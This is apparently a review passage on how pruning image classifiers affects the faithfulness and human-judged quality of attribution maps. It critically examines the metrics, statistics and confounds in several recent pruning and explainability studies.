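The left side is the class information that remains in the altered image, which determines the accuracy a classifier can reach. The test is meant to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the surviving pixel values. The second term is the information in the shape of the hole. The third term can cancel the second, but it is zero whenever the altered image shows exactly where the hole is. ROAD therefore fills each hole from the neighbouring pixels and adds a little noise, which makes the hole hard to see. An older test called ROAR retrains the network on altered images, which ROAD's filling makes unnecessary.

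Rong and colleagues designed ROAD to compare attribution methods, but pruning studies use it to compare networks, which is harder to justify. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) warns that common removal tests do not allow comparisons between models, because a model's outputs also depend on properties such as its calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy).

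A pruned network may lose more accuracy than the original whichever pixels are removed, which can make its attribution maps look better than they are. Suppose both networks start at 90% accuracy, and removing the fifth of the pixels that their maps rank highest lowers the original to 70% and the pruned network to 50%. If removing a random fifth lowers them to 85% and 65%, then removing the top-ranked pixels lowers accuracy by 15 points more than random removal in both networks, and neither network's maps are better. *EvalAttAI* (2023) handles this by rescaling every curve so that random removal always gives the same baseline.

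Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this effect in vision transformers after weight pruning. The pruned networks lost confidence faster when pixels were deleted in the map's order, which normally counts as a sign of better maps, but they also lost it faster when pixels were deleted in random order. The map's advantage over a random order fell from 0.18 for the original network to 0.14 with 70% of the weights removed and 0.01 with 90% removed. Disabling a random tenth of the internal nodes left the original network with 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned network with half and the 90%-pruned network with almost none.

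These models are transformers, and convolutional networks may be less fragile after pruning. Still, a random-order curve takes little compute, and none of the studies of convolutional networks below reports one.

### Weight pruning on ImageNette

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) make the clearest claim that pruning improves attribution maps, in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*. They trained ResNet-18 on ImageNette, which has ten classes, then repeatedly removed the smallest weights across the whole network, retraining after each removal by the lottery ticket procedure. Their description of the method shows that this is weight pruning, although their conclusion calls it structured pruning. Accuracy was 84.15% without pruning, 83.08% with 10% of the weights removed, 85.58% with 30% removed and 83.99% with 70% removed.

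They scored two kinds of map with the Gini index and ROAD, and also judged some examples by eye.

| | Plain gradients | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | Highest near 10% pruning | Highest near 20% |
| Faithfulness (ROAD) | Best near 20%, above the original at higher levels too | Unchanged up to 20%, best at 50 to 70% |
| Appearance | Somewhat sharper up to 30% | Sharper up to 30%, noisier from 50% |

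At 50 to 70% pruning, the Integrated Gradients maps looked worst but scored best on faithfulness. The scores could be right, since a network that relies on scattered pixels should have a scattered map. They could also reflect fragility, because a network with few connections left may fail sooner whichever pixels the test removes. Suwal and colleagues conclude that light to moderate pruning makes maps more faithful, which fits the results for plain gradients but not for Integrated Gradients.

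The exact positions of the peaks probably don't mean much. Accuracy drops a point at 10% pruning and then rises 2.5 points by 30%, which looks like ordinary variation between training runs. Suwal and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so chance could have placed one peak at 10% and another at 20%. They also did not retrain the full network with the images in a different order, which would have changed its maps somewhat even without pruning.

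### Concepts for the parachute class

They also examined which concepts the network used to recognize parachutes, with a method called CRAFT. It collects images that the network classifies as parachutes, cuts them into small crops and records the network's activations for each crop in a table $A$. It then splits the table into two smaller ones with no negative entries,

$$A \approx U W .$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept, a pattern of activity across the channels. Each row of $U$ lists how strongly one crop expresses each concept, so a crop of a parachute's edge might be 0.6 of a "canopy" concept plus 0.4 of a "sky" concept. Finally, CRAFT varies the numbers in $U$ and measures each concept's importance as its share of the resulting change in the class score.

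In the unpruned network, the most important concept (0.495) showed brightly coloured canopies against a clear sky. With 10% of the weights removed, the two leading concepts were small parachutes in a clear sky (0.449) and red and white stripes (0.310). At 20%, the leading concept still showed canopies, but the second was mostly blue sky. From 30%, the concepts became less distinct. The leading one mixed different kinds of canopy, and the next showed water and shorelines. At 70%, the top concept still contained stripes, canopies and suspension lines, but most of the others mixed in text, fabric or unrelated structures.

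Suwal and colleagues conclude that heavy pruning forces different patterns into the same activations. The patterns began to blur together at 30% pruning, where accuracy was highest, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this. But the evidence comes from one class out of ten, sorted by eye, and CRAFT computes a new set of concepts for every network. Running CRAFT on several unpruned networks would show how much the concepts vary without pruning.

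A blurred concept may still be faithful. Blue sky is a useful clue to a parachute when the other nine classes include churches, golf balls and petrol pumps, and a network that relies on it should have a sky concept. Frankle and Bau found that the number of units matching a concept in ResNet-50 held steady under much heavier weight pruning than this. They counted single units that matched labelled concepts across a whole layer, whereas CRAFT describes combinations of channels for one class, so both results can be right.

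### Traffic signs

In *Smaller is Better*, a companion study that included structured pruning, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained VGG-16 on American and German traffic signs, and ResNet-18 on the American ones. They removed either about 20% of the weights, layer by layer or across the whole network, or 10% of the filters and neurons. These amounts are roughly comparable, because removing a filter also makes the matching slices in the next layer unused. Removing 10% of the filters therefore eliminates about 19% of the weights in most layers ($1 - 0.9^2$).

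Suwal and colleagues claim in their title and conclusion that pruning makes explanations more transparent, but when they pruned VGG-16 after training, the Gini index of its attribution maps stayed within 0.01 of the unpruned network's on both datasets. Structured pruning before training lowered the index by 0.21 to 0.25 on the American signs. They argue that the maps nevertheless look clearer because they follow the outline of, for example, the pedestrian on a sign. The Gini index could miss this change because it ignores position. Mass and rank accuracy would have detected it, but without those scores the claim depends on how the maps look to the researchers, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

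They also expect pruning to help because it should make gradients smaller and more stable. But smaller gradients alone cannot improve either measure, since multiplying every score in a map by 0.1 changes neither its Gini index nor the order in which ROAD removes the pixels.

In the ROAD test on the American signs with plain gradients, every pruned VGG-16 network except the one that had filters removed before training lost accuracy faster than the unpruned network. On the German signs, the accuracy curves of the pruned and unpruned networks overlapped.

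Removing the pixels selected by either plain gradients or Integrated Gradients hardly reduced the unpruned ResNet-18's accuracy. Suwal and colleagues infer that its maps were unfaithful, but the network may also have recognized the signs from the remaining pixels, since ROAD fills the gaps with neighbouring colours and a traffic sign is a simple, repetitive shape. With Integrated Gradients, accuracy dropped especially sharply in the network whose filters had been pruned without fine-tuning. Pruning had already reduced that network's accuracy from 98.3% to 89.1%, so one would expect it to be fragile.

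Extra training doesn't explain the faster drops on the American signs. The fine-tuned networks had 50 additional passes through the data, but VGG-16 networks without those passes also had steeper curves. However, those networks had lost about three or four points of accuracy.

### Channels and weights in multi-task networks

Only one of these studies, *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations* (Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues, 2025), applies network slimming itself. It prunes networks that perform several tasks on the same image. The tasks include semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and estimating each pixel's distance from the camera and the surface normals, the directions in which the visible surfaces face. The networks learned from indoor scenes (NYUv2) or street scenes (CityScapes).

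| Pruning method | What it removes | Network | Data | Tasks | Sparsity tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiSparse | Weights | DeepLab | NYUv2 | Segmentation, normals | 50 to 90% |
| Network slimming | Channels | SegNet-MTAN | CityScapes | Segmentation, depth | 50 to 90% |
| HRank | Filters whose feature maps have low rank | SegNet-MTAN | NYUv2 | Segmentation, normals, depth | 50 to 93.75% |

Grad-CAM needs a single score to differentiate, but these networks produce a value for every pixel. For segmentation, Demetriou and colleagues used a version that explains all the pixels of one class together. They divided the range of depths into five bands and surface directions into eight groups, then treated each band or group as a class. Grad-CAM can then show, for example, which parts of a room led the network to predict that a wall is far away.

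They measured faithfulness with IROF (iterative removal of features). It first divides the image into small regions of similar colour and ranks these by their average attribution. It then removes them one after another, starting with the highest, and compares the network's output with its output for the intact image:

$$\mathrm{IROF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{AOC}\left(\frac{F(X_n^{\prime\, l})}{F(X_n^{\prime\, 0})}\right)_{l=0}^{L} .$$

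Here $X_n^{\prime\, l}$ is image $n$ without its $l$ top-ranked regions, $F$ is the output the test tracks, and AOC is the area over the resulting curve. Depth has no class score, so they used the relative error between the outputs for the masked and intact images. For surface normals, they used the cosine of the angle between the two outputs.

Weight pruning hardly affected faithfulness. For surface normals, the scores changed little until 90% sparsity. For segmentation, they stayed largely stable with all three methods, but fell at around 90% with slimming and HRank. For depth, they stayed steady up to about 75% sparsity, and beyond that HRank preserved them better than slimming. Demetriou and colleagues conclude that faithfulness can fall sooner when pruning removes channels or filters.

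A plausible reason for this is that removing channels from the layer that Grad-CAM uses leaves fewer patterns to combine into the map, whereas weight pruning keeps them all.

But the comparison can't confirm this, because each pruning method has its own combination of network, tasks and data. HRank and DiSparse share a dataset and two tasks but use different networks. Slimming and HRank use the same basic architecture on different datasets, and only the slimmed network used an additional method for balancing its tasks. The slimmed network reached about 70% on the usual measure of segmentation quality, while the others reached 35 to 45%. The difference in data could account for much of this gap.

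The percentages may not be comparable either. Slimming normally counts channels, and if a network loses 80% of the channels in every layer, a typical layer keeps only $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of its weights, fewer than DiSparse keeps at 90%. Demetriou and colleagues do not say which unit their sparsity figures use, so the earlier decline might only mean that channel pruning had removed more of the network. Testing this would require pruning the same trained network both ways, to the same number of remaining weights or the same accuracy.

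Demetriou and colleagues consider the risk from unfaithful maps minimal, because networks beyond the threshold also perform too badly for anyone to use. This argument is stronger if performance declines before faithfulness, as it did in depth estimation. There, the error rose with sparsity while the faithfulness scores stayed level up to 75%. IROF alone would not reveal this loss of performance, because it compares the network's outputs with each other and never with the true depth.

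### Maps that stay on the object while accuracy falls

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, used mass and rank accuracy instead. They trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers on ImageNet and removed the smallest 20% of the weights in each round, until almost none remained. They then made maps with Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and a combination of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, and compared them with outlines of the objects in VOC2012, another collection of photographs.

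They report a "sweet spot" at 15% sparsity for ResNet-18 and 25.8% for ResNet-50, where both accuracy and the map scores were higher than before pruning. The term comes from an earlier study with human raters. It's unclear how these percentages fit a schedule that removes 20% of the remaining weights at each step, since the first two steps should give 20% and 36% sparsity.

Extra training could explain the sweet spots just as well as pruning. After each round of pruning, Cassano and colleagues kept the current weights and repeated the full training schedule, so the first pruned network had trained for twice as long as the unpruned one. They did not train an unpruned network for the additional rounds. In Zhang's experiments with transformers, fine-tuning an unpruned network raised its average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89 and improved one of the scores for its maps. At 70% pruning, fine-tuning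 alone had at least as large an effect as pruning in 10 of the 14 comparisons Zhang made across measures of neurons, features and maps.

Luck is another possibility. Pruning a network almost completely takes about twenty rounds, and each network has several map scores, so some round may well beat the starting point on most of them by chance. In the same paper's test of whether pruned networks recognized silhouettes, the sweet spots listed for ResNet-18 are scattered across rounds 1, 8, 10, 12 and 14. A real optimum would more likely cover a range of neighbouring rounds.

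At higher sparsity, the two ResNets became less accurate while their mass and rank scores stayed the same or rose. Cassano and colleagues describe this as a negative correlation between interpretability and accuracy, and suggest that pruning may make the maps clearer. Yet they conclude that pruning "generally degrades interpretability". That fits one of the transformers, ViT-B/32, whose Integrated Gradients scores declined. It doesn't fit the ResNets or the other transformer, Swin, whose Grad-CAM maps scored higher with 87.5 to 98.5% of the weights removed.

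The ResNet results don't show that the maps improved, either. In one example, a photograph of a fish called a tench, the unpruned ResNet-50 answered sturgeon, and with more pruning the answer became chameleon and then Komodo dragon. The maps increasingly picked out the fish's scales and a net pattern, which may resemble a reptile's skin. A map of the scales lies on the object, so it gets a good mass score, and it may well be a faithful explanation of a wrong answer, since the network probably did use the scales. Vagueness can also raise mass and rank scores, because many photographs have their subject in the middle and a broad central patch will cover much of it.

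### When retraining is missing

The largest study of the question avoids some of these problems. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, weight-pruned ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, at every level from 5% to 95% in steps of five. They averaged over three training runs and scored Grad-CAM maps with

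$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p^{(0)} - p^{(t)}}{p^{(0)}},$$

where $p^{(0)}$ is the probability of the class for the intact image, $p^{(t)}$ is its probability after $t$ steps of masking, and $T$ is 20.

Two of the pruning methods use gradients. SNIP keeps the weights with the strongest first-order effect on the loss, and GraSP keeps those that best preserve the flow of gradients in training. With both methods, faithfulness stayed roughly level up to 95% pruning. When the smallest weights were removed instead, faithfulness held up to moderate pruning levels and then collapsed suddenly. Removing random weights brought it close to zero almost immediately.

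Khalid and colleagues credit the gradient-based criteria for the better maps, but they also trained the SNIP and GraSP networks, and not the others, on the medical images after pruning. They acknowledge this when describing the method, though the abstract mentions only the criteria. Since fine-tuning repairs so much of the damage in other experiments, it could be the main reason for the difference.

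The collapse is also ambiguous. A badly damaged network may give the same probability for every image. Masking then changes nothing, so the AOPC is zero for every map. A pruned network's score can therefore rise because the network is fragile, or fall because it is insensitive to masking, even if the map describes the network as well as before.

To explain the collapse, Khalid and colleagues looked at the layer from which Grad-CAM computes its maps. The table shows what share of that layer's gradients and activations were close to zero for the chest X-rays, with 95% of the weights removed.

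| Pruning method | Trained after pruning | Gradients near zero, ResNet-50 | Activations near zero, ResNet-50 | Gradients near zero, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.2% | 58.4% | 65.5% |
| SNIP | Yes | 30.0% | 48.7% | 76.2% |
| GraSP | Yes | 76.3% | 55.7% | 93.3% |
| Smallest weights | No | 100.0% | 3.4% | 99.7% |
| Random | No | 96.5% | 32.1% | 97.9% |

Removing the smallest weights left ResNet-50 with active channels almost everywhere but practically no gradients. Khalid and colleagues therefore attribute the failed maps to vanishing gradients rather than to missing features. Small gradients can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers rescale every map to run from 0 to 1, which cancels any uniform shrinkage. In DenseNet-121, GraSP left 93.3% of the gradients near zero, not far below the 97.9% after random pruning, yet its maps stayed faithful as measured by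 AOPC. The pattern of the remaining gradients must matter as well as their size.

The high activations may not represent features, either. A batch-normalized channel whose filter has lost nearly all its weights can still output a constant, as the deletion experiments showed. A layer full of such constants would look very active but carry no information about the X-ray.

Pruning also impaired recognition of rare diseases sooner than recognition of common ones. The faithfulness scores did not show this pattern, so a pruned network could lose much of its ability to recognize a hernia while the score for its hernia maps barely reflected the loss.

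## Human judgments of explanations from pruned networks

A computed score can't show whether people find an attribution map convincing or can use it. Weber, Merkle and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, therefore showed maps from pruned networks to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and collected 37,500 answers. They measured what they call perceived explainability, which is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Later papers cite the study as evidence that mild pruning makes a network easier to explain, and Cassano and colleagues took the term "sweet spot" from it.

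### The networks and the maps

Weber and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 on ImageNette's ten classes, where it reached 97% test accuracy. They then removed the smallest weights from its convolutional layers in steps, leaving a half, a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of those layers' original weights. After each step they retrained the network until it converged.

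This is weight pruning, so the last convolutional layer could keep all 512 channels for Grad-CAM to combine. The compression rates must refer to the convolutional weights alone, because the fully connected layers stayed intact and hold about nine tenths of VGG-16's parameters. Even the network "compressed 32 times" was therefore only about a tenth smaller overall.

Raters saw the Grad-CAM maps in two forms. A heat map lays colours over the photograph, from red for the most important regions to blue for the least. An occlusion map hides all but the 10% of pixels with the highest scores.

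### Which map looks more reasonable

In a pre-study, raters saw a photograph labelled with its class between two maps, one from the unpruned network and one from a pruned network. They chose the algorithm that seemed more reasonable, or rated both equally reasonable, without knowing which network had produced which map. All the networks had classified all 500 photographs correctly. Five people answered each task, which gave 10,000 answers. The table's two preference columns exclude ties.

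| Map | Compression | Preferred the unpruned network | Preferred the pruned network | Ties, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 2 times | 46.6% | 53.4% | 38.7% |
| Heat map | 32 times | 52.9% | 47.1% | 13.2% |
| Occlusion map | 2 times | 45.0% | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion map | 32 times | 54.2% | 45.8% | 26.4% |

People slightly preferred explanations from the lightly pruned network to those from the unpruned one, and slightly preferred the unpruned network's to those from the heavily pruned one. These differences are probably not due to chance. In about 1,530 answers about heat maps, people preferred either the unpruned or the lightly pruned network. The split was 3.4 percentage points from even, whereas chance would typically shift it by about 1.3 points.

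Experiment 1 used only heat maps and compared the unpruned network and those compressed 2, 4 and 8 times, each with every other. Raters now had five options, from "clearly more reasonable" (+2) to "clearly less reasonable" (−2). Each of the six pairs received 2,500 answers. A network's explainability index is the mean of all the answers that compare it with another network. Because the pairs have equal numbers of answers, this is

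$$E_r = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{s \neq r} \bar a_{r,s},$$

where $\bar a_{r,s}$ is the mean answer for network $r$ against network $s$. The unpruned network averaged −0.0128, −0.0104 and −0.0272 against the three pruned ones, so its index is −0.0168. The indices were 0.0071 at 2 times compression, −0.0055 at 4 times and 0.0152 at 8 times. A gain for one network is a loss for its opponent, so the four indices always add up to zero, and including another network could change them all.

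On this index, every pruned network did better than the original, and the one compressed 8 times did best. But the differences between networks are tiny on a scale from −2 to 2. The largest, 0.0272, is equivalent to moving 68 of 2,500 answers up one step.

Weber and colleagues report no significance tests, but they do give the spread of the answers, a standard deviation of about 1.25. The typical chance error is therefore about

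$$\frac{1.25}{\sqrt{2500}} = 0.025 \quad\text{for a pair, and}\quad \frac{1.25}{\sqrt{7500}} = 0.014 \quad\text{for an index.}$$

Even the largest values are barely bigger than these errors, and a result usually needs to be about twice its error to count as significant. The true errors are somewhat larger, because answers about the same photograph are related.

The network compressed 8-fold has the highest index, yet it lost its direct comparison with the one compressed 2-fold by 0.0048. Weber and colleagues point out that explainability need not be transitive, so A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. That's possible, but noise would also explain the result, because differences this small would often produce such cycles by chance.

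Raters hardly agreed with one another. Weber and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The value was 0.086 in Experiment 1, and only 0.049 for the comparison between the unpruned network and the lightest pruning.

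They also see some agreement among the raters, because the five answers to a task had an average standard deviation of 1.00, compared with 1.41 if each rater had chosen a different option. But five people answering independently would often choose the same option by chance. Given the overall spread of 1.25, their average standard deviation would be at most about 1.12, so chance accounts for most of the gap between 1.41 and 1.00.

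In the pre-study, participants preferred the lightly pruned network's heat maps by about 4 answers in 100, counting ties. In Experiment 1, which was larger, the same comparison gave a preference of only 1.3 steps per 100 answers, even though the scale allowed bigger steps. Experiment 1 therefore did little to confirm the effect.

### Naming the object from a tenth of the photograph

Experiment 2 had right and wrong answers. Raters saw one occlusion map and had to choose which of the ten ImageNette classes it showed, or "I don't know / None of the above". Weber and colleagues had replaced "tench" with "fish" and "English springer" with "dog", so that nobody needed to know species or breeds. The experiment used 500 photographs at five compression rates, with five answers for each map, which makes 12,500 answers. (The paper gives 7,500 at this point, but its total of 37,500 requires the larger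 number.)

| Compression | Explainability index, Experiment 1 | Correct, Experiment 2 | Wrong | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.0168 | 85.84% | 4.36% | 9.80% |
| 2 times | 0.0071 | 86.40% | 4.64% | 8.96% |
| 4 times | −0.0055 | 82.08% | 5.36% | 12.56% |
| 8 times | 0.0152 | 81.20% | 5.36% | 13.44% |
| 32 times | not tested | 81.32% | 4.48% | 14.20% |

Agreement was much higher here, with an alpha of 0.76. The gain from light pruning, 0.56 percentage points or 14 answers out of 2,500, is still too small to be meaningful. The fall of nearly 4 points between the unpruned network and the one compressed 4 times is harder to attribute to the raters. Most of the fall came from people who couldn't tell what they were looking at, since the share of wrong answers rose by only a point.

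Accuracy did not keep falling after that. Raters did about as well with maps from the network compressed 32-fold as with those from the network compressed 4-fold, although the 32-fold network had an eighth as many convolutional weights. Each network began as a copy of the previous one, so later networks could have inherited the effects of anything unusual that happened while the 4-fold network was retraining. Pruning several networks from separate starts would show whether the drop recurs at the same compression level.

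The effect of pruning differed greatly between classes. From no compression to 32 times compression, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 76.4% for fish, from 66.0% to 52.4% for chain saws and from 88.0% to 76.8% for parachutes. These three classes account for about 4.0 points of the 4.5-point fall in average accuracy. For dogs, accuracy rose from 90.0% to 96.0%. Light pruning did not help every class. At 2 times compression, accuracy fell by about 7 points for parachutes and gas pumps but rose by 7 for churches.

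### The case for a sweet spot

Weber and colleagues conclude that mild pruning can improve explainability without making people's decisions less accurate. Their index is best at 8 times compression, but rater accuracy was lower at every rate above 2 times, so only 2 times compression improved both measures. They add that mild pruning can also improve a network's own accuracy and its resistance to adversarial attacks, and suggest that it might be broadly useful.

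The evidence for harm from heavier pruning is stronger than the evidence for a benefit from light pruning. The pre-study found a small preference against 32 times compression, and in Experiment 2 people recognized fewer objects at 4 times compression and above. For light pruning, only the pre-study found a difference clearly larger than chance. A safer conclusion is that people found the maps about as good after half of the convolutional weights were removed.

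Extra training could also explain a real difference, as it could for Cassano and colleagues' sweet spots, because Weber and colleagues don't describe an unpruned network that was trained for the same additional rounds.

Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2025) published *Less Is More* in IEEE Access, with Merkle now as first author and Martin Nocker as a fifth. The journal version's abstract begins with the computing demands of large models, which the preprint's abstract, as revised in January 2025, does not mention.

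### A map can name the object and misdescribe the network

In Experiment 2, a map succeeds if people can recognize the object in the part of the photograph that remains visible. A hand-drawn outline of the object would do very well on this test even though it has no connection to the network. Rater accuracy has the same weakness as the computed mass and rank scores.

One of the chain saw photographs also shows a person and a tree. With the maps from the unpruned network, one of five raters recognized a chain saw. Four did at 2 times compression, all five at 4 times, and none at 8 or 32 times. According to Weber and colleagues, the maps from the networks compressed 2 and 4 times centred on the saw, while the others showed features such as the person's pose and the tree. If the unpruned network did recognize chain saws by trees and people, its maps were a good explanation of a questionable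 way to classify images, but Experiment 2 counted them as a failure.

Something similar may have happened with parachutes. In the ResNet-18 that Suwal and colleagues pruned, blue sky and shorelines became leading concepts for this class. Most raters would be unable to identify a parachute from a patch of sky, and the share of "don't know" answers for parachutes rose from 8.8% without pruning to 27.6% at 4 times compression. But those answers were for VGG-16, a different network, and nobody has checked whether it came to rely on the sky.

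Asking which map is more reasonable has a related problem. The raters knew the correct class, so they could judge a map by where they would look for a dog. They had no information about how either network reached its answer, so they couldn't tell if the less natural-looking map was the accurate one. Both networks in the pre-study were always right, so the raters' answers also don't show whether maps help people catch mistakes, which is a common reason for wanting them.

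The occlusion maps add another difficulty because they always reveal the same share of the photograph. If a network relied on 3% of the pixels, the map would also show pixels that hardly mattered, and if it relied on 30%, the map would hide most of the evidence. Weber and colleagues chose the 90% cut-off after looking at some examples, and suggest trying 85% and 95%. Showing people a central patch of the same size would be a useful control, since raters might do well without any map.

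### Asking people about the network instead

No other study appears to have asked people to compare explanations of image classifiers before and after permanent pruning. Hooker and colleagues also used human judgments in research on pruning, but their participants labelled photographs rather than assessing explanations.

The closest related work is *SPADE* (2023), which explains how a network handles one image by pruning a temporary copy of the network for that image and studying the copy. In the test with people, pruning set 99% of the weights in the fourth part of a ResNet-50 to zero. Raters saw the image, two crops of it, and a picture of the pattern that a class neuron prefers. They chose the crop that better matched the pattern or declined to answer. There were 400 tasks, covering 100 images, two class neurons per image, and pictures made with and without pruning.

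The researchers added small patches to some of the training images so that the network would learn to rely on them, which let the researchers know which part of an image had influenced the network. Raters who did not know this identified the right part in 69.8% of cases with pruning and 56.7% without it. This is much better evidence that pruning can help people understand a network, because a picture that only looked natural would not have led them to the right part. It doesn't show that a permanently pruned network is easier to explain. Pruning for one image can discard all the weights irrelevant to that image, but a network that will be used on other images still needs those weights.

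People can also show that they understand a network by predicting its behavior. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested this with 174 participants, who saw images made to activate an output unit strongly and then judged which of two new images would activate it more. The vision transformer was significantly harder to predict than ResNet-50 or VGG-16. Running the same test on one network at several pruning rates would measure whether pruning helps people understand it, without asking them which explanation seems reasonable.

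A human study of explanations from pruned networks should test the same units at every pruning rate, because people can judge only a small sample. *Capability $\neq$ Interpretability* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of nine vision and vision-language models that covered only 80 units per model, out of the thousands a typical model has.

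## Comparing a pruned network with the original

A hospital that runs a pruned classifier needs to know why that classifier flagged an X-ray, so the explanation only has to be faithful to the pruned network. The requirements are stricter when the pruned network stands in for the original. Researchers may study the smaller network to draw conclusions about the larger one, or a manufacturer may have doctors check the original's explanations and then install a pruned copy. Both practices assume that the two networks reach their answers for the same reasons.

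A pruned network can be as accurate as the original and still classify images differently or rely on different features. If each network is right on 95% of images, they can disagree on up to 10%, because their mistakes may fall on different images. Even if they agree on every image, one may recognize polar bears by their shape and the other by the snow around them.

### Correct predictions with different maps

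In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) compressed a network trained on the VOC2012 photographs. They used weight pruning, structured pruning of whole channels, and distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. They compared Grad-CAM maps with the object outlines, counting only images the network had classified correctly.

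| Network | Parameters | Overlap of map and object (AUC) | Brightest point on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.22 million | 88.79 | 80.21% |
| Structured pruning | 3.27 million | 79.98 | 75.29% |
| Weight pruning | 0.53 million | 84.13 | 75.43% |
| Distillation | 0.29 million | 78.74 | 67.26% |
| Distillation with map matching | 0.29 million | 88.06 | 79.12% |

Structured pruning reduced the overlap almost twice as much as weight pruning, although it left six times as many parameters. This fits the suspicion that Grad-CAM works less well when its layer has fewer channels to combine. However, the brightest point moved off the object about equally often under both kinds of pruning.

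Park and colleagues argue that a compressed network lacks the capacity for its usual decision procedures and relies on shortcuts instead. The outlines can't confirm this, because they mark where a person would look. The figures do suggest that a pruned network can give the right answer with a different map from the original's, which is a problem for anyone who uses the pruned network in place of the original.

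As a remedy, they add a term to the loss during fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \beta \sum_{j} \left\lVert \frac{M_s^{(j)}}{\lVert M_s^{(j)}\rVert_2} - \frac{M_t^{(j)}}{\lVert M_t^{(j)}\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2 .$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary training loss, $M_t^{(j)}$ is the original network's map at layer $j$, $M_s^{(j)}$ is the compressed network's map, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing each map by its length removes differences in overall brightness, so the penalty compares only the patterns. With this term, the distilled network's maps fitted the outlines almost as well as the original's.

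The result is less reassuring than it looks because Park and colleagues trained the network to match maps from its last convolutional layer and then judged it by Grad-CAM maps. A network might learn to produce the right map without relying on the same parts of the image. To discourage such superficial imitation, one version of their method drops random channels from the maps during training. Hiding parts of the image and comparing how the two networks respond would be a more independent test.

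### Removing only the least important neurons

Fine-tuning changes all the remaining weights, so it could explain some of the movement in Park and colleagues' maps. Tan (2024), in *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning*, apparently pruned without fine-tuning. Removing only the least important neurons did not noticeably change prediction performance but "dramatically corrupted" the explanations. Most of the popular explanation methods were not robust even to the simplest pruning algorithms, and Tan treats this as a defect of the methods.

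A small example shows how a method could fail in this way. Suppose a network with one input computes

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(100x),$$

and pruning removes the second term. The output changes by at most 0.01. But the gradient before pruning is $1 + \cos(100x)$, which swings between 0 and 2, and afterwards it is 1 everywhere. At some values of $x$, the plain gradient gives the input no credit before pruning and full credit after it. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, changes by at most 0.01 here, because its scores add up to the change in output. In a photograph with thousands of pixels, only the total has this guarantee, and credit can still move from one pixel to another.

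*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) later turns the idea into a test of explanation methods. Features and parameters that strongly affect the predictions should also strongly affect the explanations, and vice versa. A neuron that barely affects the predictions should therefore have little influence on the map.

The test is fair only if the network computes the same thing without the neuron, and stable accuracy is weak evidence of that. Suppose a network can recognize corgis by either their ears or their tails. Pruning the ear detector leaves accuracy unchanged, but a faithful map should no longer highlight the ears.

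### Scoring the similarity of two maps

Mantowksy, Mualla and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Pruning and Its Effects on Robustness*, measured how far maps moved under filter pruning. Their heatmap correlation coefficient compares the original network's map $H^b$ with the pruned network's map $H^p$ over all $n$ pixels:

$$\mathrm{HCC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\big(H^b_{ij} - \mu_b\big)\big(H^p_{ij} - \mu_p\big)}{\sigma_b\, \sigma_p} ,$$

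where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each map. The value is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and around 0 if they are unrelated. They made the maps with Deep Taylor Decomposition, which for ReLU networks amounts to the positive-only relevance rule that Yeom and colleagues used for pruning.

Their first network was a VGG-16 with 71.26% accuracy on CIFAR-100. When they pruned by filter norm or by the related method soft filter pruning, accuracy fell markedly starting at about 25% compression, and the correlation declined steadily. With HRank, both accuracy and correlation held up until about 55%. So the maps changed roughly when accuracy did, whereas Tan found that explanations changed badly while performance stayed stable. The difference could come from the attribution methods, the pruning rules or the networks.

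The comparison also included an object detector pruned with HRank. As compression rose from 25% to 50%, the correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.91 for a bird in one photograph and from 0.85 to 0.64 for a person in another. Correlations fell most clearly for large objects, whose maps more often include a little of the background.

Mantowksy and colleagues also checked whether the networks' confidence matched their accuracy. They sorted predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

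$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{S}\, \big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big| ,$$

where $S$ is the number of predictions. If half of the predictions have 90% confidence but only 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% for both, the error is 5%. At 50% compression with HRank, VGG-16's calibration error was 35% below the unpruned network's 12.61, for a 2.14% loss of accuracy. At 70% compression it was 77% lower, although accuracy had dropped further. With the other two pruning methods, the error rose rapidly once accuracy began to fall, so the improvement did not hold for pruning in general.

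Better calibration benefits a hospital that uses the pruned network, but a well-calibrated network can still be inaccurate. For example, a network that is 20% confident on every image and right on 20% of them has no calibration error. When the pruned network stands in for the original, better calibration is a further difference between them, because they now give the same image different probabilities.

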